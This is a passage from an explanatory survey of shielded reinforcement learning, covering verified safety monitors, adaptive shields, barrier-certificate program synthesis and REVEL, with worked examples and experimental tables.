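Dividing both sides by 2B gives the same test as before, with the measured gap minus the possible error on the left, and the distance covered during the step plus the distance needed to stop afterwards on the right. In the first section's example, coasting left the car with 1.6 m to spare, so the shield would block coasting if the detector could be off by 2 m.

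When the monitor rejects an action, the shield picks a replacement at random from the safe ones. Hunt and colleagues compared this method with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, on four simulated tasks. The figures are medians of at least four runs.

| Task | Reward, PPO | Reward, shielded PPO | Unsafe actions, PPO | Unsafe actions, shielded PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect crosses and avoid circles | 10.5 | 10.5 | 7,500 | 0 |
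| Cruise control | 529 | 967 | 13,983 | 0 |
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 0.233 | 0.228 | 3,733 | 0 |
| Clean up messes among obstacles | −0.25 | −0.225 | 3,819 | 0 |

The last task is designed to reward unsafe behaviour. Hitting an obstacle scatters new messes, which the agent earns reward for collecting. The shield blocks the collision regardless of the reward. Neither learner did well in the last two tasks, so their similar rewards don't establish that the shield doesn't reduce reward.

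The zeros depend on the detector meeting its error bound, which Hunt and colleagues assume and do not prove. Their images were simple, and the detector had been given pictures of the same objects. A bound on distance also does not help when the detector misses an object altogether. They acknowledge that absolute safety is hard to establish without a fully trustworthy perception system, and they suggest testing the detector against images designed to fool it.

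### Narrowing the unknowns while the system runs

A list of candidate models works when there are only a few possibilities, but the slope of a railway line can take any value and changes along the track. One noisy measurement could also eliminate the accurate model from the list. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems by proving safety once for a model with unknown quantities. The controller in this proof uses bounds on the unknowns, which the running system tightens as it collects measurements.

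The main example is a train that must stop before a given point. Suppose its brakes slow it by 1 m/s² on level track, and the designer knows only that a downhill slope could reduce this by up to 0.4 m/s². At 40 m/s, the train could need up to 1,333 m to stop. If measurements show that the slope ahead reduces braking by at most 0.1 m/s², it needs at most 889 m, so the shield can let it stay at 40 m/s for another 444 m.

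KeYmaera X proofs show that the controller is safe whenever the bounds are true, and that tightening a bound never makes a safe state unsafe. Without the second property, new information about the track could tighten a bound and leave the train outside the controller's invariant.

The other half of the method turns noisy measurements into bounds. Each reading ωᵢ is the slope's effect at position xᵢ, with a random error whose typical size σ the designer knows. The designer also knows that the effect changes by at most k per metre. A weighted average of readings, with weights λᵢ that add up to 1, then gives an upper bound on the effect at the current position x:

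Σ λᵢ(ωᵢ + k·|x − xᵢ|) + σ·z·√(Σ λᵢ²)

The bound is wrong with probability at most ε, and z depends only on ε. For ε = 10⁻⁸, z is about 5.6. If σ is 0.1 m/s², a single reading needs a margin of 0.56 m/s², while an equally weighted average of 25 readings needs 0.11 m/s². However, readings from further away add more to the k·|x − xᵢ| term. The best weights therefore depend on the track and the sensor, and Feng and colleagues use a second learned policy to choose them.

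This second policy also decides how to allocate a *safety budget*, the total probability of failure that the designer tolerates. Every new bound uses up some of the budget. When the budget runs out, the shield keeps its existing bounds and stops learning new ones from measurements. The policy must choose which readings to use before seeing them, since it could otherwise keep only the most favourable. For a similar reason, it can't use the same reading in two control steps.

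This guarantee differs in kind from JSC's. The whole run is safe with probability at least one minus the risk budget, provided the real noise and track satisfy the assumptions. The experiments allowed a total risk of 10⁻³ when the agent trained in one fixed environment, and 10⁻⁷ per episode when the environment changed between episodes, which adds up to at most 10⁻³ over 10,000 episodes.

Feng and colleagues compared agents using their shield with agents using no shield and agents using a JSC-style shield that never updates its bounds. All the agents received the inferred bounds as inputs, so the comparison isolates the effect of the shield using them. Each result is an average over three runs.

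| Task | Unshielded return | Unshielded crashes in training | Adaptive shield, return | Fixed shield, return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train going up and down one hill | 8.3 | 111 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Train on varied, irregular tracks | 10.0 | 103 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Train on varied, smoother tracks with a noisy sensor | 9.5 | 94 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Robot finding a bridge at night | 3.9 | 326 | 4.2 | −5.0 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 987 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

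Neither kind of shielded agent crashed. On the irregular tracks, the fixed shield reduced return by 4.2 points and the adaptive one by 0.9, so most of the loss came from the designer's incomplete knowledge of the track, which measurements could improve. The benefit of measurement was clearest for the robot, which isn't given the bridge's location. A shield that ignores the robot's observations can never let it cross. With the adaptive shield, the robot learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it saw the bridge. These are small simulations built to fit the models. The shield's computations took at most 15% of the training time.

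### Who writes the model and the proof

A user of KeYmaera X supplies the equations of motion, the controller's options with their conditions, and the invariant, and the prover checks whether the claim follows. Feng and colleagues counted 32 claims to prove across their case studies. The prover handled 27 automatically or with a trivial hint, and an experienced user could prove each of the other five in under an hour. That estimate excludes the time needed to devise the model and invariant, and they describe specifying and proving such models as a nontrivial skill.

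Experts can reuse this work, as Hunt and colleagues did when they took verified models of cruise control and obstacle avoidance from earlier papers. The 2019 model updates also save labour, because they repair the proof whenever they change the model. If the unknowns are single numbers and the equations of motion have polynomial solutions, an algorithm can settle, without human help, every claim that Feng and colleagues' method generates.

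A prover rejects false claims, but it accepts true claims that don't describe the real system. In the paper by Hunt and colleagues, the worked formula requires the distance to an obstacle to stay *above* ε, while the sentence explaining it reverses the inequality. A reader can spot that slip, but a similar one inside a model could produce a valid proof about a car that behaves differently from the real one.

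Two papers from 2026 propose having foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind current chatbots, do some of the writing. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) would use them to extract requirements from documents, suggest simplified models and draft specifications. Separate tools would check that the drafts are consistent, trace back to the original requirements, and agree with the system's observed behaviour. A verified safe controller would still take over at run time, as in Simplex. The paper also proposes that perception components report their uncertainty and the conditions under which they are reliable, which would replace a single fixed ε with a description closer to how detectors fail.

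*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that when an agent meets something new, a language model write a specification and a small program describing how the environment behaves. A model checker such as Storm, on which Pranger and colleagues built Tempest, checks the program against the specification and returns counterexamples. The language model then revises the program, which the agent uses to plan or learn. These programs would be probabilistic models like those in the previous section, so the method fits finite-state shields better than KeYmaera X proofs.

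Neither proposal is a tested system. Zheng and colleagues set out a research agenda, and Delgrange's paper appeared in a conference track for speculative ideas. Delgrange cites earlier experiments in which agents learned models with measurable errors, but he presents the loop as future work and warns that the generated programs may be inconsistent. The automation that researchers have tried in this line of work is more modest and consists of KeYmaera X's proof search and the 2019 model updates.

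A language model that drafts the equations would save an expert's time, but the prover still couldn't check whether they describe the real environment. Delgrange gives the example of a warehouse robot that trained in the main corridor and then considers a shortcut it has rarely used. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has never encountered the forklifts that drive there.

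## A verified program synthesized from a trained network

A person using a theorem prover devises the fallback and its invariant, and the prover checks them. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that finds both automatically. After training, the method searches for a short program that acts roughly like the neural policy, proves that program safe, and uses it as the network's fallback.

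The method needs only the action the network outputs in a given state, not access to the network's internals. The user supplies the equations of motion, the starting states, the unsafe set and a *sketch*, which is a program with its numbers left blank. In the experiments the sketch was a *linear law*, which multiplies each state variable by a fixed number and adds the results. For a system with two variables x and y, the law is a = θ₁x + θ₂y, and the search has to find θ₁ and θ₂.

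### Imitating the network

A fallback that acts like the network disturbs the task less when it takes over, but it also has to stay out of the unsafe set. The search therefore runs each candidate law in simulation and subtracts points at every state according to how far the law's action is from the network's, with a large penalty for unsafe states.

The search then improves the law by trial and error. It picks a random direction δ in which to change the numbers θ, tries a small step ν each way, and compares the two scores:

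θ ← θ + α · [(score(θ + νδ) − score(θ − νδ)) / ν] · δ

Here α sets how far θ moves. The search repeats this until θ settles.

Reinforcement learning could also look for θ directly, without first training a network. Zhu and colleagues tried this on an inverted pendulum, a rod that the controller has to balance upright, with the control action limited to between −1 and 1. Neither of the two learning methods they used found a safe linear law, despite much tuning of rewards and learning rates. With a trained network as a guide, they quickly found a law that met the limit. The evidence is weak, since it comes from a single task and different tuning might have worked, but it suggests that a network can be easier to train than the simple program that later replaces it.

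The search tests a law only on simulated runs, so a high score doesn't prove that the law is safe.

### Barrier certificates

The proof takes the form of a *barrier certificate*, which is a function E that gives a number for every state. It has to satisfy three conditions:

1. E(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s.
2. E(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state s.
3. E(s′) − E(s) ≤ 0 for every step from s to s′ that the model allows while the program acts.

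E starts at or below zero and never increases, so the states with E(s) ≤ 0 form an inductive invariant. E is positive in every unsafe state, so the system can never reach one.

A simple example is a system with one variable x that shrinks by a tenth at every step, so x′ = 0.9x. The variable starts between −1 and 1, and the states beyond −3 and 3 are unsafe. The function E(x) = x² − 4 is a barrier certificate. It is at most −3 on the starting states and more than 5 on the unsafe ones, and each step changes it by 0.81x² − x² = −0.19x², which is never positive. The invariant is the interval from −2 to 2, where E(x) ≤ 0.

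To find E for a harder system, the user chooses a maximum degree, and the method takes E to be a polynomial with unknown coefficients. Each of the three conditions then requires some polynomial to be non-negative on some region. This is difficult to check directly, so a solver searches for coefficients that make the polynomial a sum of squares, which can't be negative anywhere. If a condition matters only in one region, the solver can first subtract a multiple of an expression that is non-negative there. In the example, the unsafe states satisfy x² − 9 > 0, and E(x) = (x² − 9) + 5, so E is positive on all of them.

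This search is a *semidefinite program*, a type of optimization problem that solvers handle efficiently when it is small. It has this form only because the method has already fixed the law. If the solver had to find the law and the certificate together, the unknowns in one would multiply those in the other, making the problem much harder. Zhu and colleagues use the commercial solver Mosek.

A failed search doesn't show that the law is unsafe. The law may have a certificate of a higher degree, or one whose conditions hold without the polynomials being sums of squares.

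### Adding branches until every starting state is covered

One linear law often can't keep the system safe from all the starting states. The method therefore builds a program with several branches, each with its own law and invariant, by repeating these steps:

1. A solver called Z3 looks for a starting state that lies outside every invariant found so far. If there is none, the program is complete.
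2. The algorithm draws a box around that state, at first wide enough to take in all the starting states.
3. It searches for a law that imitates the network from the starting states inside the box, and then for a barrier certificate for that law.
4. If it finds no certificate, it halves the box and goes back to step 3. If it finds one, it adds the law and the invariant as a new branch and returns to step 1.

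The uncovered state in step 1 is a *counterexample* to the claim that the program is finished, so the procedure is called *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis* (CEGIS). According to *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025), researchers first devised CEGIS to fill in sketches of ordinary software, and pairing an imprecise learner with a formal verifier works surprisingly well on many problems.

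The finished program checks the invariants in order and applies the law for the first one that contains the current state. Each law keeps the system inside its own invariant, so the union of the invariants is an inductive invariant for the whole program.

### The Duffing oscillator

The worked example in the paper is a Duffing oscillator, which behaves like a weight on a spring that stiffens as it stretches. With displacement x, velocity y and control action a, its equations are:

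- x changes at the rate y
- y changes at the rate −0.6y − x − x³ + a

The weight starts with x between −2.5 and 2.5 and y between −2 and 2. Both must stay between −5 and 5, and the controller should bring the weight to rest at x = y = 0.

The algorithm first draws the starting state x = −0.46, y = −0.36. It finds the law a = 0.39x − 1.41y, together with a barrier certificate of degree 4:

E₁ = 20.9x⁴ + 2.9x³y + 1.4x²y² + 0.4xy³ + 29.6x³ + 20.1x²y + 11.3xy² + 1.6y³ + 25.2x² + 39.2xy + 53.7y² − 680

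Z3 then finds a starting state where E₁ is positive, x = 2.249 and y = 2. The second round produces the law a = 0.88x − 2.34y and another certificate:

E₂ = 12.8x⁴ + 0.9x³y − 0.2x²y² − 5.9x³ − 1.5xy² − 0.3y³ + 2.2x² + 4.7xy + 40.4y² − 619

Evaluating both polynomials at the corners of the starting region shows which corners each branch covers. A branch's invariant contains a state if the branch's polynomial is zero or less there.

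| Starting state | E₁ | E₂ | Law that applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = −2.5, y = −2 | −1 | 213 | First |
| x = −2.5, y = 2 | −62 | 105 | First |
| x = 2.5, y = −2 | 561 | −105 | Second |
| x = 2.5, y = 2 | 1,678 | −7 | Second |
| x = 2.249, y = 2 (the counterexample) | 1,129 | −164 | Second |

The first invariant covers the left side of the region and the second covers the right. They overlap near the middle, where the program uses the first law. Z3 confirms that no starting state lies outside both, so the loop ends after two rounds.

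At run time the shield applies the switching rule from the first section. It uses the equations to predict the state the network's action would lead to, and allows the action if either polynomial is at most zero there. Suppose the weight is passing x = 0 at a velocity of 3.9, and the controller acts every 0.01 seconds. Only the second invariant contains this state, where E₂ = −22.

- If the network proposes a = 2, the next state has y = 3.90 and E₂ = −24, so the shield allows it.
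- If the network proposes a = 12, the next state has y = 4.00 and E₂ = 7. E₁ is positive too, so the shield refuses the action.
- The second law then acts with a = −9.1, which slows the weight to y = 3.79 and brings E₂ down to −57.

The refused action was safe. From a velocity of 4, the second law would have slowed the weight before x passed 1.5, far from the limit of 5. The shield refused the action because the state lies just outside the invariant, a region described by a degree-4 polynomial. A better-shaped invariant would have allowed the action, so the degree that the user chooses affects how permissive the shield is.

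### Fifteen benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on 15 simulated control problems with 2 to 18 state variables. For each problem, they trained a network, synthesized a program with invariants of degree 4 or less, and simulated 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps. Synthesis took between 41 seconds and 20 minutes on a desktop computer.

In seven of the benchmarks, including a satellite, a motor and a data centre's cooling system, the network never failed and the shield never intervened. These results show that the method can produce a verified program for such systems, and that the shield leaves a well-behaved network alone. They don't test whether it prevents accidents. The other eight do:

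| Benchmark | State variables | Branches | Unsafe runs, network alone | Interventions with shield | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 2 | 2 | 182 | 185 | 6.4% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 3 | 60 | 65 | 9.7% |
| Cartpole | 4 | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% |
| Self-driving | 4 | 1 | 61 | 236 | 4.7% |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 1 | 36 | 64 | 8.7% |
| 4-car platoon | 8 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 3.2% |
| 8-car platoon | 16 | 1 | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% |
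| Oscillator | 18 | 1 | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% |

With the shield on, none of these systems became unsafe. The pendulum had to stay within 23 degrees of upright, and without the shield its network broke this limit in 60 of the 1,000 runs. The shield intervened 65 times in 5 million steps, so nearly every intervention seems to have prevented a failure.

The last two benchmarks in the table look worse because interventions far outnumber failures. Zhu and colleagues checked whether the shield was too cautious. In the 8-car platoon, a line of vehicles that must keep a safe distance from one another, every intervention occurred in a state that was unsafe for the network to act in. After each correction, the network made another unsafe choice at the next step, so the program kept correcting it until the platoon reached states that the network could handle.

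The oscillator here, which is not the Duffing example, combines a two-variable switched oscillator with a 16-variable filter whose output must stay below a threshold. Under the network's control, the output often hovered around that threshold. Of the shield's 93,703 interventions, 74% prevented an unsafe decision, so about 24,000 were unnecessary. Zhu and colleagues attribute these to the large penalty for unsafe states in the imitation score. When the network makes many unsafe choices, the penalty outweighs the reward for copying it, and the search produces a program that is safer than necessary and less like the network.

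They also attribute the 21% increase in running time to the number of interventions. Interventions are probably only part of the cause, because the shield intervened in just under 2% of the steps and applying a linear law takes very little computation. The check runs at every step, and a general polynomial of degree 4 in 18 variables has 7,315 terms. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) describe running the shield alongside the policy as a significant computational overhead of shielding in general.

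### The program without the network

Once the program is proved safe, a designer could discard the network and use the program alone. Zhu and colleagues compared the program alone with the shielded network by measuring the average number of steps each took to bring the system to a steady state. The shielded network took fewer steps on all 15 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Shielded network | Program alone | Ratio |
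|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving | 145.9 | 513.6 | 3.5 |
| Cartpole | 681.3 | 1,912.6 | 2.8 |
| Data centre cooling | 14.6 | 40.1 | 2.7 |
| Lane keeping | 375.3 | 643.5 | 1.7 |
| Oscillator | 693.5 | 1,135.3 | 1.6 |
| Pendulum | 44.2 | 58.6 | 1.3 |
| DC motor | 11.9 | 12.2 | 1.03 |

The network's benefit varies a lot by task. On the motor it saves 0.3 of a step, so an engineer might prefer the program, which fits on one line and needs no monitor. On the self-driving task, the network finishes in under a third of the time the program takes. On the oscillator, the network is still 1.6 times as fast as the program, even though it produced so many unsafe actions.

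The comparison covers only speed, not fuel, comfort or anything else a designer might care about. The program also came from imitating the network, and an engineer who designed a linear controller for speed might have done better.

### Invariant degree and permissiveness

A polynomial of higher degree can follow the boundary of the safe states more closely, so a shield built from it should refuse fewer safe actions. But it also has more coefficients to find and more terms to evaluate at each step. To measure these effects, Zhu and colleagues repeated the synthesis for three benchmarks with maximum degrees of 2, 4 and 8, and a time limit of two hours.

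| Benchmark | Degree | Time to verify | Interventions | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | Over 2 hours | – | – |
| Pendulum | 4 | 22.6 s | 40,542 | 7.8% |
| Pendulum | 8 | 23.6 s | 30,787 | 8.8% |
| Self-driving | 2 | Over 2 hours | – | – |
| Self-driving | 4 | 24 s | 128,851 | 7.0% |
| Self-driving | 8 | 25.1 s | 123,671 | 26.9% |
| 8-car platoon | 2 | 172.9 s | 43,952 | 8.4% |
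| 8-car platoon | 4 | 540.2 s | 37,990 | 9.2% |
| 8-car platoon | 8 | Over 2 hours | – | – |

These counts are much higher than those in the main experiment, where the pendulum had 65 interventions rather than 40,542, the self-driving task 236 rather than 128,851, and the platoon 1,080 rather than 37,990. The degree can't be the reason, because the main experiment also used a maximum of 4. Zhu and colleagues don't explain the gap. It may come from a different network or safety limit, since elsewhere in the paper they use other limits on the pendulum's swing and larger networks, which needed thousands of interventions on the pendulum and over 100,000 on a self-driving task. The figures in this table are comparable only with one another.

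In the table, raising the polynomial degree from 4 to 8 cut interventions by 24% for the pendulum and 4% for self-driving. The shield's added running time grew only slightly for the pendulum, but rose from 7% to 27% for self-driving. The number of terms explains the difference. A polynomial in the pendulum's two variables has up to 15 terms at degree 4 and 45 at degree 8, while one in the self-driving task's four variables has up to 70 and 495.

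For the platoon's 16 variables, the number of possible terms rises from 4,845 to 735,471, and the solver ran out of time. *Joint Differential Optimization and Verification for Certified Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends linear program relaxations for such systems, because they scale better to many variables, and semidefinite programs only for systems with few variables and low degrees. When its method finds no certificate, it works out how to change the controller to get closer to one, whereas Zhu and colleagues' algorithm only tries a smaller box.

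A degree that is too low can be just as bad. For the pendulum and self-driving tasks, the algorithm found no adequate invariant of degree 2. A user who started there would have waited two hours without finding one, then found an invariant of degree 4 with under half a minute of verification.

### Reusing a network in a changed environment

Since the shield is separate from the network, an engineer can replace one and keep the other. Zhu and colleagues tested this by training large networks, with 1,200 and 900 neurons in their two hidden layers, and then changing the simulated system. Instead of retraining the networks, they gave the synthesis algorithm the new equations and had it build a new shield. Each result again covers 1,000 runs.

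| Benchmark | Change | Unsafe runs, network alone | Interventions with new shield | Time to build the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | Pole 0.15 m longer | 3 | 8 | 239 s |
| Pendulum | 0.3 kg heavier | 77 | 8,748 | 581 s |
| Pendulum | 0.15 m longer | 76 | 7,060 | 483 s |
| Self-driving | New obstacle to avoid | 203 | 108,320 | 392 s |

Each new shield prevented all the failures. Training one of these networks took at least 1,500 seconds, so building a shield was about three to six times as fast. The time saved would matter more for networks that take days to train.

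The self-driving experiment is the most demanding test because the network had never encountered the obstacle. Without the shield, the network failed in a fifth of the runs. The shield intervened about 108 times per run to steer the car around the obstacle. Zhu and colleagues don't report a performance measure for this experiment, so it isn't clear how well the car drove with the shield. With that many corrections, the network may have been driving fairly poorly.

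The engineer also has to know that the environment has changed, and how. The shield has nothing like the previous section's model monitor, so if the pendulum became heavier without anybody noticing, it would keep checking actions against the old weight.

### What the proof covers

The guarantee covers deployment but not training, because the algorithm needs a trained network to imitate. All the training in these experiments took place in simulation. An engineer could use the finished shield to protect the training of a second network on the same system. REVEL, covered in the next section, updates the program while the network is still learning.

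The proof also relies on the equations of motion, which must be polynomials for the sum-of-squares method to work. A pendulum's equations contain a sine, so the designer has to replace it with a polynomial. For a swing of up to 23 degrees, the first two terms of the sine's series are accurate to about 0.0001.

The model also treats time as a series of short steps. It uses *Euler's method*, which assumes that each variable keeps changing at its current rate until the next step:

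s′ = s + t · f(s, a)

Here f gives the rates of change, and t is the length of a step, 0.01 seconds in the experiments. The proof therefore covers only the state at each hundredth of a second in this approximation, while the proofs in the previous section also cover the continuous motion between decisions. The error is usually small at this step length. In the Duffing example, a push of 12 would move the weight by 0.0395 in the first hundredth of a second, and Euler's method gives 0.0390. But the errors can add up, and the proof accounts for them only if the designer includes them.

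The model can include them in a *disturbance* term, an unknown quantity that has fixed upper and lower bounds and is added to the rates of change. The third condition on E must then hold for every value within those bounds. In the lane-keeping benchmark, this term represents the curvature of the road.

At run time, the shield as printed in the paper predicts a single next state and checks whether that state is inside the invariant. This is enough only when there are no disturbances. Otherwise, the monitor has to check every next state that the disturbance bounds allow, as the switching rule in the first section requires.

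The synthesis may also fail to produce a program. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their loop may never terminate, since the box can keep shrinking without the solver finding a certificate, and Z3 can keep finding new uncovered states. The loop terminated on all 15 benchmarks. Success also depends on the sketch. If no combination of linear laws can keep a system safe, the user needs a different sketch, and choosing a suitable one may take knowledge of the system. If the loop finishes, the result is sound whatever sketch the user chose.

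### When imitation fails

The first stage assumes that a linear law resembling the network can also be safe. Xiong and Jagannathan, who both worked on the 2019 paper, question this in *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They report that imitation works well only when the network's objective agrees with the safety rule, and that with more complex objectives it often fails to produce a linear law that the verifier can prove safe. For instance, a network trained to drive a robot fast gives poor examples of how to keep the robot stable.

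They therefore ignore the network when building the fallback. Their laws come from the *linear-quadratic regulator*, a standard control engineering method for computing the linear law that best holds a system near a chosen state without too much control effort. Randomly varying the method's settings gives a family of laws. For a drone in changing wind, some will suit wind from one side and some from the other.

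Their program also differs from Zhu and colleagues' in switching between laws according to the time rather than the system's state. It picks a law from the family every k steps. A search algorithm tries different sequences of laws. For each one, it computes the *reachable set*, which contains all the states the system could be in at each step given the possible starting states and noise, and derives a lower bound on the probability of safety. It discards a sequence as soon as it can show that another is at least as good.

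The method scales to systems with over 800 variables, compared with 18 in the 2019 experiments, and the shield protects training as well as deployment. However, the guarantee is narrower. The method handles only linear systems directly, so a designer must approximate others as linear and treat the error as noise. The safety guarantee usually covers a fixed number of steps and holds with high probability. It extends to all future steps only if the search finds that the reachable set has shrunk back inside an earlier one, after which it can't grow again.

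### Certificates that are themselves neural networks

More recent work replaces the polynomial with other functions. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the usual approach, in which E is a small neural network. Such a network can approximate any continuous function, so the user doesn't have to guess a degree. Training adjusts the network until the conditions hold on a sample of states, and a verifier then has to confirm that they hold for all the states in between. Many methods join the two phases in a CEGIS loop, where the verifier's counterexamples become new training data. One tool that does this for both certificates and controllers is FOSSIL, which is unrelated to the vision system of the same name in the previous section.

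Language models can also propose certificates, and *BarrierBench* (2025) evaluates them on this task. For systems with a control input, the model is given the equations, the starting states and the unsafe set, and must propose a function B and a controller that work together. As in Zhu and colleagues' work, the first two conditions are that B is at most zero on the starting states and positive on the unsafe ones. A wrong proposal does no harm if a sound checker tests it against the conditions, because the checker will reject it regardless of its source.

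Some researchers use certificates to prove the neural policy itself safe, which removes the need for a separate program. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) does this for trained controllers. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for NN-controlled Systems with Neural Barrier Certificate Guidance* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) alternates between training the controller and verifying a barrier certificate for it until the controller is proved safe. These methods can certify only a safe network, but the program of Zhu and colleagues can take over from an unsafe one, such as the oscillator's network, which failed in more than a third of its runs.

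## REVEL: updating the verified fallback while the network learns

Zhu and colleagues synthesize their program only after training, so it can't protect the network during training. A static shield can, but somebody has to write its fallback before the network has learned anything, and that fallback is often crude. The network must then spend all of training inside the region that the crude fallback can keep safe. REVEL, which Anderson and colleagues presented in 2020, starts with such a fallback and replaces it during training with better ones, each with its own proof. In their experiments, REVEL replaced the fallback five times per training run.

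### A proof for every policy

During training, each unfinished policy acts in the environment to collect the data that produces the next one. Training therefore runs a whole sequence of policies π₀, π₁, …, πₙ. Let C(π) be the probability that policy π causes a safety violation. Anderson (2023), in *Neurosymbolic Approaches to Safe Machine Learning*, his doctoral dissertation, states the aim of safe exploration as:

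maximize the expected reward of πₙ, subject to C(πᵢ) ≤ δ for every i

Verified exploration is the strictest case, δ = 0. Any possible accident then violates the safety requirement, however unlikely it is, so the worst-case model P# can replace the probabilities. Let reach₁(π, S) be the set of all states that P# allows one step after a state in S when π acts. Applying the same operation again gives reach₂, reach₃ and so on. A policy is verified if none of these sets, computed from the initial states S₀, contains an unsafe state. An inductive invariant proves this for every number of steps at once.

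Verifying the network after every update was impractical with the verifiers that Anderson and colleagues tried, which could not handle even one network in half an hour. In their reply to the NeurIPS reviewers, they say that training needs thousands of such proofs. Even at half an hour each, a thousand proofs would have taken about three weeks.

### The program and the combined policy

REVEL avoids verifying networks by working with two classes of policy. The first contains *piecewise linear programs*, which serve as fallbacks. Such a program lists tests χ₁, χ₂, … with matching laws g₁, g₂, …, and applies the law for the first test that the current state passes. Each test is a linear inequality or a combination of several. The laws are linear, like those in the previous section, but may also add a constant.

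The second class contains *combined policies* (g, φ, f), where g is a fallback from the first class, φ is its invariant and f is a neural network. A combined policy follows the switching rule from the first section.

The safety proof for that rule depends only on g and φ, so REVEL needs to run the verifier only when g or φ changes, however often training updates f.

The worst-case model also has to be piecewise linear, so that the verifier handles only linear pieces. Anderson and colleagues wrote these models by hand. Where the physics contains a curve, such as the sine in a pendulum's equations, they enclosed it between linear bounds. For example, when x is between 0 and π/2 radians (90 degrees), sin x lies between 2x/π and x. At 1 radian, these bounds are 0.64 and 1, and the true value is 0.84. The model allows any value between the bounds, and a designer can narrow the gap by using more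 pieces.

### Lift, update, project

Each round of REVEL starts with a verified fallback g and its invariant φ, and has three steps.

The **lift** step trains a new network f to imitate the fallback g, which gives the combined policy (g, φ, f). This policy initially behaves almost exactly like the fallback alone, so the round starts from known behaviour.

**Update.** An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm improves the combined policy by trial and error. It adjusts only the network, replacing f with f + η∇J, where ∇J is the estimated direction in which changing f raises the reward and η is the step size. When the fallback acts, the action does not depend on f, so the network learns little from that step. (REVEL's regret bound, which the next section covers, gets worse as interventions become more frequent.)

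In the projection step, the algorithm searches for a new program g′ that the verifier can prove safe and that imitates the improved policy as closely as possible. It also computes a new invariant φ′. The next round starts from the pair (g′, φ′).

One reviewer of the paper by Anderson and colleagues objected that, in the lift step, the network may copy the safe starting program imperfectly, which could lead to an unsafe action. Anderson and colleagues replied that the imitation affects only the network f. If f copies the program g poorly, it may propose dangerous actions, but the monitor blocks them. The reviewer accepted this.

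A poor imitation in the project step does lose some of what the old network learned. In the algorithm as written, the lift step trains the next network from the new program alone, so that network has to relearn anything the program can't express.

Both imitation steps can use DAgger, a standard method for training a student to copy a teacher. A student trained only on the teacher's own runs would soon make small errors that lead it to states the teacher never visited, where it would have no guidance. DAgger therefore lets the student act, records what the teacher would have done in each state the student reached, and retrains the student on all the data so far. In the lift step, the program is the teacher and the network is the student, and these roles are reversed in the project step.

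### Mirror descent and PROPEL

This three-step loop is a form of *mirror descent*, a method for finding the best member of a restricted set that is hard to search directly. Imagine a walker looking for the lowest point on a narrow footpath across a hilly field. The walker steps straight downhill, usually leaving the path, and then returns to the nearest point on it. Repeating this gradually leads to lower parts of the path. In REVEL, the footpath is the set of verified programs and the field is the set of combined policies. The downhill step has to happen in the field because a program full of if-tests gives no usable slope, whereas a network does.

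Mirror descent allows different definitions of "nearest". Each one comes from a convex function M and measures the distance from v to u as:

D(u, v) = M(u) − M(v) − ⟨∇M(v), u − v⟩

If M(u) is half the squared length of u, then D(u, v) is half the squared distance between u and v. For two policies, this means comparing the actions they choose in the same states.

REVEL takes its loop from PROPEL, a method for finding short programs that perform well. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019) introduced PROPEL, which alternates between improving a network and imitating it with a program, so each program becomes the starting point for the next network. Earlier methods fully trained a network and then looked for a program to imitate it, as Zhu and colleagues' synthesis does, but such a program can perform much worse than the network.

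Verma and colleagues tested PROPEL on TORCS, a car-racing simulator, with 25 runs per track. On one track, the hand-written controller that PROPEL started from had a best lap of 313 seconds, and the final program had a median best lap of 94 seconds. A program made by imitating a finished network a single time took 108 seconds. Networks alone were faster, at 79 seconds, but 24% of them crashed, compared with 4% of PROPEL's programs. On the hardest track, 92% of the networks and 16% of the programs crashed.

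PROPEL has no safety requirement, however, and its cars also crashed during training. It adds the outputs of the program π and the network f, so the action is π(s) + f(s). The network changes every action, so a proof about π alone doesn't apply. REVEL replaces the sum with a switch and restricts the project step to programs that pass verification.

### A cart on a ridge

A small example shows how the project step works. A cart stands on the rounded top of a ridge, x metres to the right of the crest, with negative values of x on the left. If nothing holds the cart, it rolls away from the crest and ends each step half as far away again. A motor moves it by a metres per step, and a gust of wind by up to 0.25 m either way:

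x′ = 1.5x + a + w, with w between −0.25 and 0.25

The motor shuts down if a command exceeds 2 m in either direction. The ground drops away 1 m to the left of the crest and 4 m to the right, so the unsafe states are x < −1 and x > 4. The cart starts at the crest and earns more reward the farther right it is.

The hand-written fallback is a = −x, which brings the cart halfway back to the crest at every step, apart from the wind. Its invariant is the interval from −1 to 2. From x = −1, the worst gust leaves the cart at −0.75, and from x = 2 it leaves the cart at 1.25. The invariant can't extend beyond 2 because the fallback would then command more than 2 m and shut down the motor.

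To keep the arithmetic short, every law in this example has the form a = −kx, with one coefficient k to choose. REVEL's laws have one coefficient per state variable, plus a constant.

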